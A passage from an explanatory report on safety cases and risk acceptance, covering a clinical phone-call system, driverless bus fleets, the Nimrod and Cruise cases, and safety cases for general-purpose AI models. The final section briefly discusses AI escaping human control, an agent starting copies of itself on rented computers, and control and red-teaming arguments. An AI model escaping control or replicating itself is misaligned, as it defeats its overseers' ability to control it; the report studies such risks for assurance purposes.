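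*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply PRAISE to a real system, Dora, which telephones patients for routine clinical conversations. Twelve British hospital trusts had commissioned it. Its best-established use is checking on patients after cataract surgery. In one comparison with an eye specialist, Dora identified 94% of the patients who needed further attention and correctly cleared 86% of the others. In another study, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

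These figures alone raise the question of whether the benefits and risks are fairly distributed. The hospital saves hundreds of appointments, and most patients avoid an unnecessary journey. But Dora would miss about six of every 100 patients with a problem, or between 2 and 15 given the study's uncertainty. Whether that is fair depends on how serious the missed problems are and how easily those patients can reach a clinician when they get worse.

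The team worked through the template in four workshops. The most unexpected result was that clinicians' autonomy emerged as a priority for further evaluation. An analysis of clinical safety alone might well have concentrated on patients and missed this, which is some evidence that the template is useful. But the participants were Kaas and colleagues themselves, including staff of Dora's developer, and workshops with a wider range of people were still to come. They identified no inequalities affecting the hospitals or the developer, but note that this does not mean there are none.

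### Three ways to replace a city's buses

It is hard to weigh deaths, carbon emissions and freedom of choice against one another because they have no common unit. McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, work through this problem for an imaginary city that wants to replace 50 diesel buses with electric vehicles that drive themselves. Its public transport has to provide about 250,000 passenger-kilometres a day. There are three options:

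- Fleet A has 250 two-seat and 250 four-seat light vehicles, which passengers can summon at any time.
- Fleet B has 125 of each, plus 25 buses on fixed routes.
- Fleet C has 175 shared shuttles for up to eight passengers.

The table combines their results. The signs compare each fleet with the present buses, from ++ for much better to −− for much worse, with 0 for no real difference. For travellers, the sign before the slash is for the availability of transport and the sign after it is for autonomy.

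| Concern | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rank | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon dioxide per day | 11,250 kg | 21,750 kg | 11,500 kg |
| Lone travellers | ++ / ++ | + / + | 0 / − |
| Large families | −− / −− | − / − | + / + |
| Families with a pushchair | − / −− | − / − | + / 0 |
| Disabled people with a parking badge | −− / −− | −− / − | 0 / − |
| People over 60 with free travel | ++ / 0 | ++ / 0 | + / 0 |
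| Bus drivers' jobs | −− | − | −− |
| Maintenance jobs | ++ | + | + |

Some of the entries are less reliable than they look. The safety ranking relies on crash-test scores for each type of vehicle, and buses score badly because their weight makes them more dangerous to a pedestrian they hit. But buses carrying 20 people each need to drive only 5,000 kilometres to provide 100,000 passenger-kilometres, while light vehicles carrying two people each need to drive 50,000. Pedestrians would meet far fewer buses, so the ranking could change if the planners estimated injuries per passenger-kilometre. The carbon figures also depend on occupancy. A shuttle emits 46 grams per passenger-kilometre with five people on board but 77 grams with three.

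#### Why not add up the scores?

If the planners counted each plus as 1 and each minus as −1, the ranking would depend on how they grouped travellers. For travellers and jobs together, Fleet A would score −5, Fleet B −3 and Fleet C +1. If they divided lone travellers into students, shift workers and tourists, and gave each group the same entries, the totals would be +3, +1 and −1, which reverses the order although nothing about the fleets has changed. The sum also gives a tourist's convenience the same weight as a disabled person's ability to reach the city centre.

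McDermid and colleagues avoid measuring all the concerns in a common unit. They first set a separate minimum standard for each concern, much like the upper limit in ALARP. If the city allowed at most 50 grams of carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre, Fleet B would be excluded, since it averages 87. With a limit of 100, it would remain. The city might also reject Fleet C unless lone travellers had some control over who shared a shuttle with them late at night.

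The next step is to check whether any remaining fleet is at least as good as the others on every concern. If one were, the city could choose it without weighing carbon against convenience. None of them is. Fleet C comes closest, but it puts bus drivers out of work and limits the freedom of lone travellers and disabled people.

The next step is to change the options. The city could retrain the drivers, let badge holders drive their own cars into the centre, and add some light vehicles for people who want to travel alone. The participants might use reflective equilibrium before these changes to identify the conflicts they cannot resolve, and again afterwards to decide whether to accept the revised plan. This approach helps because it doesn't treat the first set of options as fixed. But extra cars in the centre bring back some of the traffic, and light vehicles are less safe than shuttles, so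 the planners have to recalculate the table after each change. At some point they will still have to choose between things they cannot measure on one scale.

### Objections to an ethical argument

#### Principles do not settle conflicts

Porter and colleagues respond to Munn's criticism that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated and toothless because their terms are vague, engineers ignore them and nobody enforces them. They say PRAISE defines its terms, connects them to detailed engineering evidence and has an explicit place for trade-offs. They also expect regulators to make ethical requirements harder to ignore.

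This answers part of the objection, because a rule against risk without benefit excludes some designs. But once every group gets some benefit, much depends on the meaning of "equitable", which Porter and colleagues define as treating people fairly in light of existing injustices. That definition gives the city a reason to reject a risk of 40 in a million for wheelchair users and 0.8 for everyone else, but it does not establish whether 5 for wheelchair users and 0.8 for everyone else would be fair. "Grossly disproportionate" is vague too, but British courts and regulators have had since 1949 to work out what it means in practice. PRAISE has very few precedents, and Habli and colleagues themselves said in 2025 that case studies on actual AI systems were urgently needed.

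#### Reflective equilibrium can justify many outcomes

People with different convictions may reach different but coherent conclusions. For example, to work out what a fair society would be, Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing a society before they know their own place in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. In the shuttle example, this means choosing A, where nobody's risk exceeds 2 in a million. Harsanyi thought they would consider their chance of ending up in each position. With a 2% chance of being a wheelchair user, a person's overall risk is 1.6 in a million under B and 2 in a million under A, so they would choose B.

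Porter and colleagues hold participants to a shared aim, which they think is more practicable than asking them to pretend they don't know who they are. Hansson doubts that a final equilibrium can be reached, because new tensions keep arising, but still considers the process of adjustment valuable. That seems right, because even if the discussion doesn't produce a unique answer, it can reveal that an apparent conflict has an engineering solution, or that one group's agreement depends on a promise the city has not yet made.

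A requirement that nobody make an unpalatable compromise could also give every group a veto. Hansson similarly argues that requiring actual consent would let any resident stop all the others from driving. Deadlock also harms people, because the diesel buses keep running while the participants argue. The organisers therefore need to decide in advance what happens if the participants can't agree.

#### Engineers lack the mandate

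Safety engineers can estimate the probability of a brake failure, but they have no public mandate to decide how much risk disabled people should bear so that others can be safer. McDermid and colleagues agree that it is too much to expect one technically trained person to have both the competence and the responsibility for all these concerns. They divide the work between three levels. Engineers supply information about each option, managers choose and run the system, and governments set laws and limits such as a maximum carbon footprint. They also want some engineers to learn ethics or environmental science in depth so that they can lead mixed teams.

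Their example shows why this division is necessary. The pluses and minuses in the table are their judgements, made without asking lone travellers or disabled people. That is fine for an illustration, but a real council could not present such a table as evidence of what its citizens want.

Engineers make ethical choices even when the safety case leaves ethics out. An engineer who chooses the detector with the best overall accuracy, for example, has decided that errors involving wheelchair users matter no more than other errors, however unequal the error rates are. Recording that choice at least allows someone with more authority to overrule it.

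Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) make a more radical criticism in *The AI Safety Paradox*, a review of 333 sources on AI in engineered systems. They find that measurable improvements in safety often come with new harms, sometimes to different people. For example, cameras that protect workers in a dangerous factory may depend on images labelled by exploited, badly paid workers elsewhere. Some harms also appear slowly. Working with robots can reduce physical risk, but studies in China, Germany and the United States have found that exposure to robots is correlated with more depression. Coldicutt and colleagues argue that the power to decide which of these outcomes matters most lies outside traditional assurance frameworks.

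PRAISE can include the people who label images, and Porter and colleagues warn against leaving out serious harm to keep the analysis manageable. But they do not settle how far along the supply chain, or how far into the future, the analysis should go. A template also cannot force a company to invite its suppliers' workers to a meeting. Coldicutt and colleagues are therefore right that better documents are not enough when the affected people have no power over the decision. The documents are still useful, because those people can use a published list of who bears which risk to challenge the decision.

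#### Other values may dilute safety

A developer who lists enough benefits could make almost any risk seem proportionate, including dangers that a traditional safety case would have exposed. If robo-taxis killed more pedestrians than human drivers do, for example, the developer could still argue that they are convenient, reduce emissions and help tourists.

PRAISE contains a partial safeguard, because only risks that the developers have already managed and found tolerable are supposed to enter the justice argument. The minimum standards that McDermid and colleagues set for each concern work in the same way. A city should therefore apply its limit on individual risk and the gross disproportion test before comparing the options that pass for fairness, privacy and autonomy. Otherwise it could sacrifice one group's safety for another group's convenience.

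People should occasionally accept slightly more risk for the sake of fairness, privacy or autonomy. Continuous video inside a taxi might prevent a few assaults, but passengers could reasonably prefer a camera that they switch on with a button when they feel threatened. British law on reasonable practicability allows for the money, time and trouble needed to reduce a risk, but it is not obvious how to include a loss of privacy in that calculation. Developers can use an ethical argument to defend the button openly, as long as they also state how much protection passengers lose without continuous video.

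Broader arguments can also distract developers from basic safety work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of the recent work on safety cases for the most advanced AI models because it concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to release. They compare this with aviation, where safety comes from engineering decisions throughout an aircraft's development, not just from passing tests. An ethical argument can fail in the same way if developers write it at the end. While the shuttle is still being designed, developers can fairly easily plan for wheelchair access and for enough pictures of wheelchair users. Once the city has bought the fleet, they will be under pressure to argue that 40 in a million is acceptable.

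## Who accepts the remaining risk, and when acceptance lapses

Suppose the city buys design B anyway, almost nobody complains, and the council reports that the public has accepted the shuttles. The lack of complaints does not show that there is good reason for wheelchair users to bear their risk. They may not know that it is 49 times everyone else's, or they may have no other way to get across town.

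### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance, the fact that people go along with a risk, differs from acceptability, the judgement that there is good reason to ask them to. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) argues that policymakers tend to focus on acceptance and so overlook ethical aspects of risk, particularly when a technology affects other countries or later generations. For example, nobody can survey the people who will live near a nuclear waste store in 500 years. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that keep learning after their release, adds that people may accept a technology only because they lack information or realistic alternatives.

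The public can also refuse a risk that is acceptable. *Risk Within Reason* argues that society overreacts to vivid dangers and frontier technologies while it neglects voluntary risks such as driving and diet. Roeser's *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* takes nearly the opposite view, that emotions can draw attention to morally important features of a risk we would otherwise miss. Each seems right about some cases. If a resident dislikes the shuttle because it looks eerie, the council has little to act on, but a resident who is angry that the operator profits while the crossing warden bears the danger has noticed something the death rate doesn't measure. The council has to find out why a resident objects before it can tell which kind of objection it is.

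### Which risks people accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the public's standard for acceptable risk from its behaviour. Starr compared the deaths per hour of exposure with the money value of the benefit for activities from hunting and skiing to electric power. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities as from imposed ones.

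This method has the same weakness as HSE's limits, because it records what people have put up with. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's results, mention surveys as another way to find out what society prefers. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), recruiting them through the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and asking them to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the activities and technologies were too risky as they stood, so existing risks were a poor guide to what these people found acceptable. They would tolerate more risk from voluntary activities, but control, familiarity and knowledge of the danger also mattered.

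The sample was small and hardly typical, but later studies with more hazards found similar patterns. Slovic summarised these patterns in 1987 with two factors. "Dread" combines a lack of control, deadly or catastrophic results and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown" risks are new, hard to observe or slow to appear. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

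An automated shuttle outside a school scores badly on both factors. Pedestrians cannot control it, the technology is new and the victims could be children. Some of these features affect whether the warden's risk of 2 in a million a year is acceptable, though they do not change the risk itself. Lack of choice and unfair distribution are reasons to demand more of the operator. Novelty is also a reason, mainly because it makes the estimate less certain.

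#### How much safer automated vehicles must be

In 2018, Peng Liu and colleagues asked different groups, 499 people in all, whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. According to Claims Journal (2018), self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones before people accepted them equally. By that standard, a self-driving shuttle replacing minibuses that carry a risk of 3 in a million would need a risk of 0.6 to 0.75 in a million.

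Drivers may demand so much because a car that is safer than the average driver could still sound like a step down to them. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a study by Nees in which most respondents rated their own driving as better than average. It also cites evidence that pedestrians and cyclists view automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers do, which makes sense because other people's driving endangers them.

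British respondents seem less demanding. According to DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 3.7% would use an automated vehicle slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver. The share rose to 36.8% for one equally safe, 56.5% for one slightly safer and about three quarters for one much safer. In a second survey, from February 2025, support for widespread introduction was almost twice as high if the vehicles would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% than if the numbers stayed the same.

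A 10% improvement is much smaller than a fourfold one, so survey answers depend heavily on the question asked. People who are willing to ride in a vehicle may also not be willing to have one drive past their child's school. A council can use these surveys to anticipate opposition, but turning "four to five times" into an acceptance criterion would be a mistake.

A good safety record does not guarantee acceptance. Waymo's cars have had less than a fifth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Yet *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years and more comfortable with fully automated trains. The most common worry was malfunction. A possible explanation comes from Scheer and Sonnberger, who write about energy technology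 and argue that people accept or reject the companies and institutions behind a technology as well as the technology itself.

### Who can accept a risk, and on whose behalf

Several people or bodies may have to accept the remaining risk, and each has authority over a different part of the decision:

| Who accepts | What they can agree to | What they cannot settle | Records they need |
|---|---|---|---|
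| Person exposed | A risk to themselves, if they understand it and are free to refuse | Risks to anyone else | The information they received, their alternatives and how to withdraw |
| Representative body, such as a council | How a community shares the risks and benefits | Exceptions to legal limits | Who took part, their objections, the replies and any conflicts of interest |
| Regulator | Whether the system meets the law, and on what conditions | Whether the community should want the system | The assessors' challenges, the developer's answers and the conditions |
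| Accountable manager | That the organisation will run this version and pay for its safeguards | Consent on behalf of the public | Hazards still open, the version approved, a named signature and a review date |

A passenger can accept the risk for the convenience of the shuttle, but cannot accept it on the warden's behalf. The warden cannot refuse the risk without giving up the job, so a signed consent form would mean little. It also would not release a British employer from its duty to reduce the risk. The council can speak for both the passenger and the warden, provided it has heard from them. The manager has the most power to control the danger but the weakest claim to speak for them, because the manager's organisation gains from the service.

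A signature is useful only if everyone knows what it means. An older UK government procedure for military safety cases defines three kinds of signature. Signatories who "agree" a report say that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation. Those who "endorse" it say that it meets policy and good practice. Those who "authorise" it say that it may be issued, and also commit themselves personally. An engineer who checked the brake data can agree the report without accepting the risk of the whole shuttle on the town's behalf.

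When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to say who should answer for it. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues propose adding diagrams to the safety case that link people and organisations to the decisions, actions and omissions they are responsible for. A gap in the diagram may reveal a safety task that nobody has taken on. They treat moral responsibility as answerability, meaning that others can properly ask a person to justify what they did, which rules out software even when it causes an accident.

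They also warn of the "liability sink", an operator who takes the blame for AI outputs they did not create and could not easily correct. One of their examples is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was plainly at fault, but Uber's engineers had built software that did not expect pedestrians away from marked crossings, and its managers had decided to rely on one person to watch the road for hours. A record of who accepted those two risks, and why, would have made it harder to treat the accident as one person's lapse.

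### Consultation that changed a decision

In a deliberative consultation, participants receive information, question specialists and discuss the matter with one another before they give their views. Britain's Department for Transport commissioned Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues to study public attitudes this way because earlier work had found that people did not clearly understand the "careful and competent" driver standard. A deliberative consultation takes longer than a poll, but it shows why people hold their views as well as how many hold them.

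Random selection is not enough if one small group bears most of the risk. In the city, 2% of residents use wheelchairs, so a panel of 50 would include one wheelchair user on average. The city would have to recruit more wheelchair users deliberately, while the engineers can still change the design.

Canada's plan for used nuclear fuel shows what consultation can achieve. In 1998 a federal panel led by Blair Seaborn reviewed a proposal to bury the fuel deep in the rock of the Canadian Shield. After public hearings, the panel concluded that the concept was technically safe enough for that stage, but that it lacked broad public support and the government should not adopt it as it stood. A 2002 law then required the waste producers to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which had to compare deep burial with storage at the reactors and storage at a central site.

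After three years of public discussion, the organisation recommended a fourth plan in 2005, which was to bury the fuel in stages, monitor it, keep it retrievable for a long period and build only where a community was willing to host the site. The government adopted this plan in 2007. In November 2024 the organisation chose a site in Ontario, after the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation both agreed to continue.

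The rock and the radioactivity were the same in 2005 as in 1998, but the public had gained the power to refuse a site, and later generations would be able to reverse the decision. The waste producers ran the process, and it still ended in deep burial, which they had wanted from the start. Even so, the powers to refuse and reverse are substantial conditions, because a community that can refuse a site has a different relationship with the engineers from one that is only given information.

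### What a reviewer must challenge

People who accept a risk rely on someone having checked the safety case. An RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official report, examined why the aircraft's safety case had not prevented the fire.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The executive summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* records that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups.

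A reviewer did not need expertise in fuel pipes to ask about an open hazard. In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described how officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The staff who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

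The 30 years of flying should also have been questioned as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning implies that such a record alone would give about even odds of another 30 years, provided nothing changed. But the aircraft were ageing and the RAF was using them much more heavily.

Haddon-Cave recommended giving front-line staff a major role in writing safety cases and renaming them "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Haddon-Cave also passed on a list of traps from the safety researcher Tim Kelly, including the "apologetic safety case", which explains away a known defect because redesign would cost too much. Another trap is a shortage of people who can criticise an argument rather than build one.

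#### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an MIT specialist in system safety, thinks the problem lies in the safety case method itself, not just in a few bad documents. She examined the method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised the case against it in a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and reviewers have the same bias. Regulators would need many more staff and expertise in every kind of argument a company might choose. Leveson counted about one inspector for each offshore rig in Britain, but about 60 for 3,500 installations in the United States. Civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on prescriptive rules.

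In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson replies that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for this reason, and that Leveson underrated their role. Prescriptive rules also rest on the unproved claim that whoever follows them will be safe. They suit a uniform fleet such as the US Navy's submarines better than oil platforms that all differ. This is a good defence of safety cases in countries with strong regulators, but in making it Wilkinson concedes much of Leveson's point about countries without them. AI regulators may be closer to the second situation, because they have few precedents and the companies they face know far more about their own models.

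Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, requires developers to look for reasons to doubt each step of the argument before they write the next. If the town claims that a remote operator can stop a shuttle in time, a "rebuttal" is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded case in which the operator was too slow. An "undercutting" challenge weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false, for example by showing that the operators in the test each watched one shuttle but will watch six in service. An independent review follows. Hawkins's simplified insulin pump example shows how the method works, but not whether it reduces bias.

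A reviewer could also ask a separate team to write the strongest case that the shuttle is unsafe. If the team finds nothing serious, that is better evidence of safety than another approving signature. A single score for confidence in the whole argument is much less useful. NASA (2016) found that proposed methods for calculating such scores can give implausible results.

#### The evidence that safety cases work

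In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found that even the main study of whether safety cases work relied on published literature and on interviews in which people reported their own experience. They point out that money spent on a safety case can't be spent on other safety work, so a safety case is best judged against the alternatives.

Wilkinson cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that British safety case rules improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But better identification of hazards does not necessarily mean fewer accidents, and major accidents are too rare to show whether the rules reduced them.

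Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York who answered Leveson on the mailing list, suggested studying smaller questions, such as which errors reviewers are good at finding and whether telling them that a system is probably safe makes them less critical. Researchers could plant known errors in a safety case and count how many the reviewers catch. Until such results exist, a regulator has good reason to require a safety case as a record of the developer's reasoning, but little reason to treat a polished one, on its own, as evidence of safety.

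### Conditions for continued acceptance

People base an approval on what they know at the time. Van Lier and colleagues therefore set three conditions for accepting the risk that a robot will act against human values.

The risk must be *limited*. Besides probability and severity, Van Lier and colleagues consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm can be reversed and whether small risks might add up. The risk must also be *justified*, which depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. This overlaps with the justice argument about sharing risks and benefits. Finally, the assessment must remain *modifiable*. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of a playground that was safe when it was built but now burns children in hotter summers.

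Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in stages. Developers first test what the robot can do and make its appearance match its abilities, and a group of specialists then decides where it may work. The robot is next placed in an organisation such as a hospital or museum, where staff can supervise it and rule out unwanted behaviour. It may enter private homes only after this stage, within limits based on that experience. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages, and nobody has yet shown that lessons from a museum apply in private homes.

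The third condition is also harder to meet than to write down. An approval is modifiable in practice only if the town keeps an alternative to the shuttles for as long as it might need one. If the town sells its minibuses and dismisses the drivers, it can still vote to withdraw the shuttles, but residents would then have no bus.

### When to reopen the decision

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* provides for periodic reviews of military safety cases. A fixed date is useful because it requires somebody to look even when nothing seems wrong. Some events should prompt a review sooner:

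| Trigger | Example for the shuttle | What the town must reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A new housing estate doubles the number of children at the crossing | Whether the tests still match real use |
| Retraining | The supplier updates the pedestrian detector | How much of the old test evidence still counts |
| New use | The council adds a late-night service | Hazards that the safety case never covered |
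| Incident | The shuttle stops too late, even if nobody is hurt | Whether the risk estimate was right |
| Better practice elsewhere | A nearby town fits a cheap sensor that halves its risk | Whether the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable |

The town should set the thresholds in advance, since it will be tempted to explain away bad news later. Suppose it accepted a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 approaches, and the shuttle meets somebody on the crossing 200 times a day. The town should expect 0.73 failures a year. Three or more in a year would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so three seems a reasonable threshold. But if the true rate rose to four times the accepted one, the shuttle would reach three failures in a year only 56% of the time, so the town could easily run a much more dangerous service for a year or two without noticing.

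Milder events give an earlier warning. If the shuttle normally brakes late 40 times a month, 60 or more late stops would occur by chance in only about one month in 500. The town could notice the increase within weeks, before anyone was hurt. It would still have to check that late braking is related to the failures it is worried about, because a shuttle that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake at all.

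### How Cruise lost its permits

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were obstructing fire crews, but the decision belonged to the state. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the request of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

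On 2 October, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along the road. One accident could not show that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, but it revealed a hazard in the software. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and so pulled over, as its designers intended. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a crash. A reviewer who had asked when it would be the most dangerous response might have thought of a person under the car, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

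On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars because it held that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play it in full over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

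Regulators relied on Cruise for most of what they knew about its cars. By leaving out the worst part of an accident that caused a serious injury, the company gave them less reason to trust its other reports. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. The recall dealt with the known hazard but did not bring back the permits, and in December 2024 Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service.

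## When the model has no fixed use and the worst case is catastrophic

A robotaxi permit covers one kind of vehicle doing one job in one place, but general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no such limits. One person may use a model to draft a letter, another to write software for a hospital and a third to ask how to make a poison. Some researchers also fear that future models will help terrorists kill millions of people, or will escape human control. Developers still have to justify the remaining risk without a fixed operating context, an agreed acceptance criterion or a good estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are.

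### The missing context and criterion

Before engineers can argue that a system is safe, they have to decide what the system includes. Long (2026) describes this in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* as drawing a boundary between the parts the designer is responsible for and the environment. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things nobody on the project can control. The engineers then state the conditions under which the system is supposed to be safe.

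For the town's shuttle, the boundary might include the vehicle and its remote operators, and the conditions would include the route, the speed and the weather. Both are harder to define for an AI agent that can write and run its own programs. If the agent starts a copy of itself on a rented computer, it is unclear whether the copy is part of the system or its environment. The stop-sign example listed 1,728 combinations of conditions, but nobody could list everything people might ask a language model to do. Long adds that engineers usually consider harm from intended use, not deliberate misuse. With a language model, that would leave out much of what people worry about.

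There is also no agreement about which hazards to include. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model whose training rewarded something other than what its developers wanted. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or earlier, and who should decide. Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, that there is still disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

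The acceptance criteria for shuttles and power stations give very different limits for an event that would kill everyone. HSE's limit for a member of the public, taken alone, would allow a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction, because nobody's individual risk would exceed it. Minimum endogenous mortality would allow about 1 in 400,000. If HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people were reduced in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 800 billion for 8 billion deaths. Nobody designed these rules for extinction, and nothing in them justifies extending one rather than another. GAMAB doesn't help, since it is hard to name an equivalent system whose risk people have accepted.

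Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are also unsettled. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which argues against building AI more capable than humans, quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton once said 10% was a reasonable number for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion he put the existential threat at more than 50%. Unlike the risk of car accidents, the risk of human extinction can't have a record of past cases that would correct a bad estimate.

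### The arithmetic of a catastrophe

Suppose a safety measure would completely remove a risk that AI kills all 8 billion people, and preventing each death is worth an illustrative £2 million. The loss would be £16 quadrillion, and the benefit of the measure is that sum multiplied by the probability:

| Probability of the catastrophe | Benefit of removing the risk | Most a developer must spend with a disproportion factor of 10 |
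|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £1.6 trillion | £16 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | £16 billion | £160 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | £160 million | £1.6 billion |

A measure such as a long delay before release might cost £5 billion. At a probability of 1 in a million, the developer must adopt it even with a disproportion factor of 1. At 1 in 100 million, the developer may refuse it even with a factor of 10. The answer depends on the unknown probability and hardly at all on the disproportion factor, which mattered so much for the shuttle's sensor.

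With a factor of 10, the developer may refuse the £5 billion measure only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 1 in 32 million. The developer would have to prove this, which by the 3/n rule would take about 96 million trials without a catastrophe, each a worldwide release of a comparable model.

Refusing a safety measure is even harder to justify because HSE requires the refusal to hold up despite uncertain inputs. If the best estimate of the probability is 1 in a million but the true figure could be a hundred times higher, the developer may have to spend up to £16 trillion. No company has that much money, and inability to pay is no defence. A regulator who applied the test strictly would therefore forbid the release. That might be the right decision, but it would rest on the highest probability the regulator could not rule out.

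The money value is also unreliable at this scale because it is based on small changes in risk. Somebody who would pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death does not have £2 million to pay to avoid certain death. The £16 quadrillion is roughly 180 times what the world produces in a year.

Feakins and colleagues say that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem because a developer may release the model once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate. But if the loss is infinite, removing any chance of it has infinite value, so no finite cost can be disproportionate. Withholding a model might also carry a tiny chance of catastrophe, for instance if the model would have helped stop a pandemic. Releasing and withholding it would then both have an infinite expected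 loss, and the calculation could not rank them. ALARP can be applied when the loss is very large but finite, but only by someone who can estimate the probability.

Developers can still use the calculation to rank measures against the same danger. Suppose one measure costs £100 million and removes half the risk, while another costs £10 million and removes a tenth. The second removes twice as much risk per pound, whatever the probability of the danger. The developer needs to know those fractions, which is difficult, but easier than knowing the chance of extinction.

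### Four kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out an influential structure for safety cases about catastrophic risk. It deals with the lack of a fixed use by limiting the safety claim to a "macrosystem" and a fixed period. The macrosystem is all the running copies of a model, together with the surrounding software and the people who review its outputs. When the period ends, the developer has to make the case again.

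The developer first describes this macrosystem and what it will be used for. The developer then turns "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to prevent, such as someone taking the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) off the company's servers. Next, the developer justifies assumptions about the setting, such as whether customers will follow the terms of service, and divides the macrosystem into smaller parts. Finally, the developer assesses what each part could do alone and what the parts could do together. Assessing them together matters when millions of copies run at once, because copies that are harmless separately may cause harm together.

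For the parts, Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond:

| Argument | Why the AI will not cause a catastrophe | Why the robber will not take the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It lacks the necessary skills | The robber is an infant |
| Control | Restrictions prevent it | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | It behaves well even though it could do harm | The robber does not steal |
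| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure |

An inability argument begins with a red team, a group of specialists who look for ways to cause harm with the model. Testing directly whether a model can develop a biological weapon would be dangerous, so the team designs safer tasks that anyone able to develop one could also perform, such as answering technical questions on the subject. A model that fails these tasks may still have skills that ordinary prompts don't reveal, so the developers train it on examples of people performing the tasks and test it again. They must also argue that the red team found roughly the strategies that real attackers would find, and that new software built around the model will not soon make it more capable. The argument is stronger if the model fails even much easier versions of the tasks, because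 a modest improvement is then unlikely to make it dangerous.

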